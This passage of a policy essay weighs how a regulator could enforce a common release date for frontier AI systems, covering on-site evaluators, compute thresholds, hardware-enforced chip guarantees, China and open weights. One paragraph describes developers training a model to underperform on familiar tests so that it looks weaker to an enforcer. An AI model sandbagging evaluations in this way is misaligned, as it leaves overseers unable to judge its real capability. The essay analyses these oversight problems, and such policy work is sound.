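An enforcer cannot hold back a system it does not know about. Embedded evaluators are the most direct way to find out about such systems, because they work inside the company. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who keep examiners on site at large banks. Under its current arrangement with METR, Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication.

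To enforce a common release date, these evaluators would have to answer fairly simple questions: which systems exist, who is using them, and for what. A long wait gives them more chances to find a hidden system. If they have a 10% chance of noticing it in any month, they have a 47% chance of finding it within six months, and a monthly chance of 30% raises this to 88%. But today's evaluators have access only because the companies allow it. A company that wanted to break an agreement could restrict that access first, so the law would have to guarantee the access and treat its loss as a breach.

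Comparing the systems is harder. Computing power now looks less useful as a measure than it once did, although it leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity bills. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 pose systemic risk. But in December 2026 Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of the computing power used had usually been too high. California's threshold therefore seems to miss several of the most capable systems in the world.

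Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. The frontier could therefore advance a long way even if every developer obeyed a fixed limit on computing. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so counting chips remains useful for finding out who could build a frontier system, but it is a bad way to judge whether two systems are equally capable.

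Amodei has moved in the same direction. In September he suggested either limiting computing power for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety measures. He now prefers the second, because it rewards a company for making its models safer. This rule is sensible, but it serves a different purpose from simultaneous deployment, since a leading company with excellent safeguards would pass and could release its model six months before anyone else.

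The most basic problem with testing capability directly is measurement error. On the METR chart mentioned earlier, the best scores rise by about 29 points a year. Suppose each system's score has a standard error of three points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 4.2, so the enforcer can be confident of a real difference only when the gap exceeds about eight points. That is more than three months of progress, roughly the lead that American companies now have over one another. The enforcer might therefore be unable to tell a tie from the lead that the policy is supposed to remove.

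Developers would also have reasons to distort the result. Under a ceiling, the leader gains from a low score and could train its model to do badly on familiar tests. A follower wanting to keep its place in the group would try to look stronger than it was. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or progress towards self-improving AI, and that OpenAI's blueprint would have a government centre develop them later with the companies it measures. Legal definitions may take just as long to settle. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not decided which incidents count.

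### Guarantees built into chips

A more technical proposal would have the chips enforce the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, describes AI chips in which a second processor monitors the main one inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second processor could prove to outsiders that a computation followed certain rules, or block one that did not. A companion report by Aarne and Petrie considers international agreements that rely on such chips, including agreements meant to preserve a balance of power.

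The most useful feature for a common release would be a mutual veto, meaning the chips would accept new instructions only if every party to the agreement had signed them with its own cryptographic key. Each developer could load its finished system onto the chips in advance, and none of the systems would run for customers until all the parties had signed, so nobody would need to trust a rival's promise to wait. The chips could also block the use of a system awaiting release to train its successor, although they would have to distinguish that work from safety research, which often looks similar.

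A veto also lets any party block everyone. If ten parties each have an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten sign is about 60%. The parties could let a majority decide, but then a minority could be bound by rules it had rejected. They could also make the veto expire on a fixed date, which would prevent permanent obstruction, but a party might have a good reason to refuse after that date and be unable to.

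Such chips could also allow controlled deployment, in which one state's AI system runs on chips in another state. The owner's weights would stay encrypted, so the host could not copy them. The host could confirm that the system was following agreed rules and that the owner could not secretly change it. A country with no frontier developer might then have a system as strong as anyone's from the first day, without anyone releasing weights that could not be recalled. That country would still depend on someone else's training, and confirming that the system runs as agreed would not rule out a secret loyalty.

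The main difficulty is that the party with the most reason to cheat would often have physical possession of the chips. A government with a good laboratory and several years might defeat almost any enclosure, so inspectors would still have to visit. Older chips without the mechanism would also remain a problem for some time. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, older chips would still make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. Each state would also have to trust whoever designed and made the new chips, which would be difficult for China if the chips were American.

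### China, open weights and outsiders

A national law reaches every developer that sells in that country, including those that never wanted an agreement, but it cannot make a foreign developer delay sales elsewhere. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. If the March system waited until September, a Chinese developer six months behind the leader would have a comparable one at about the same time. Someone who wants near-equal systems may welcome this, but few American officials would, so an American agency could probably delay a release only while the lead over China looked safe.

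Talks between the two governments have not changed this. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September, the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, both of which Amodei applauds in his second essay. At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he did not describe any. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this.

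In the talks, the two governments agreed to keep talking and to have a channel for warning each other about incidents. They announced no limit on capability, no inspections and no rule about releases. The channel is useful because a government that hears quickly about a runaway system can protect itself. The governments could also use it to build some trust before attempting anything harder. But neither can use it to find out what unreleased systems the other's companies have.

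Two of Amodei's aims may be somewhat at odds. He wants to cooperate with China on safety and also to tighten controls on the chips it can buy. The controls would lengthen the American lead, giving American companies more time to wait for one another. But they would also give China less reason to join a scheme whose stated aim was to keep the strongest systems equally capable.

An enforcer can hold a closed system at any time by ordering the company to stop serving it, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but it can hold an open model only before the developer publishes the weights. Chips could block a particular file, but changing the weights even slightly would produce a different file with almost the same behaviour. Chips that ran only approved models would solve this, but the approver would then decide what every computer with those chips may do. An enforcer could ignore open models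 well behind the frontier, but it would have no good way to respond to one that matched the systems it was holding.

For closed systems developed abroad, Altman's idea of using access as leverage is more promising. A developer that broke the agreed release date could lose the right to sell in every participating country, and its government could lose early access to the members' systems. This would work well against a company that depended on those markets, but a developer with a large home market and its own chips would have much less to lose.

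### Who controls the enforcer

Anyone who can hold back every frontier system until a chosen date has great power over the economy and national defence. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president has already taken much of this power without authority from Congress. It accepts that an administration may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects to one person deciding in secret. The president could let one party's national committee have the newest models before an election and deny them to the other party's, or delay one company's system while approving one from a rival his family had invested in. Officials could also demand control over a model's answers as a condition of its release.

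The think tank consistently opposes the administration, and it presents these scenarios as hypothetical. But the structure it describes is real. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose access to its own customers, and a company in that position may find it hard to refuse.

Requiring comparable systems to be released together would prevent an enforcer from favouring one company by approving its system first, but would make it easier to hold up every company, because a single decision could delay them all. If the government kept access for itself during the delay, it would have several frontier systems that nobody else could use. An agreement meant to reduce concentration risk would therefore need to limit the government's own use during that period as strictly as the companies' use.

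In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether AI companies should police themselves at all, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning. That doubt applies more strongly to a private agreement among companies than to Amodei's proposed law, which would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs. Companies would still have considerable influence over the agency enforcing that law. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge, and recommends public consultation and stated reasons for each change.

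To reduce the danger of executive control, the Center for American Progress proposes that Congress authorise only temporary restrictions, require disclosure and court review, and possibly give itself the power to override decisions. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process, so that decisions are not arbitrary or secret. In its coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the White House to publish its review framework, but accepted that the government might keep some parts confidential for national security.

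These safeguards would probably work better for a common release date than for emergency action. The June suspension lasted 18 days, less time than a court usually needs to decide a case. A date set months in advance leaves time for a lawsuit, and a rule that applies to every covered developer gives a judge something definite to check. Courts would have more trouble reviewing technical findings, such as whether two systems were comparable, and would probably defer to the agency on them.

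The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency doesn't act. If systems stay on hold until the agency approves them, a president could block them indefinitely by leaving the agency short of staff. If developers can release them once a deadline passes, as in OpenAI's blueprint, the same staff shortage could let systems out untested. Congress could set a short deadline and let the agency extend it once, with published reasons and a court's approval. Even then, the agency would need enough testers to finish on time when several developers submitted their systems together.
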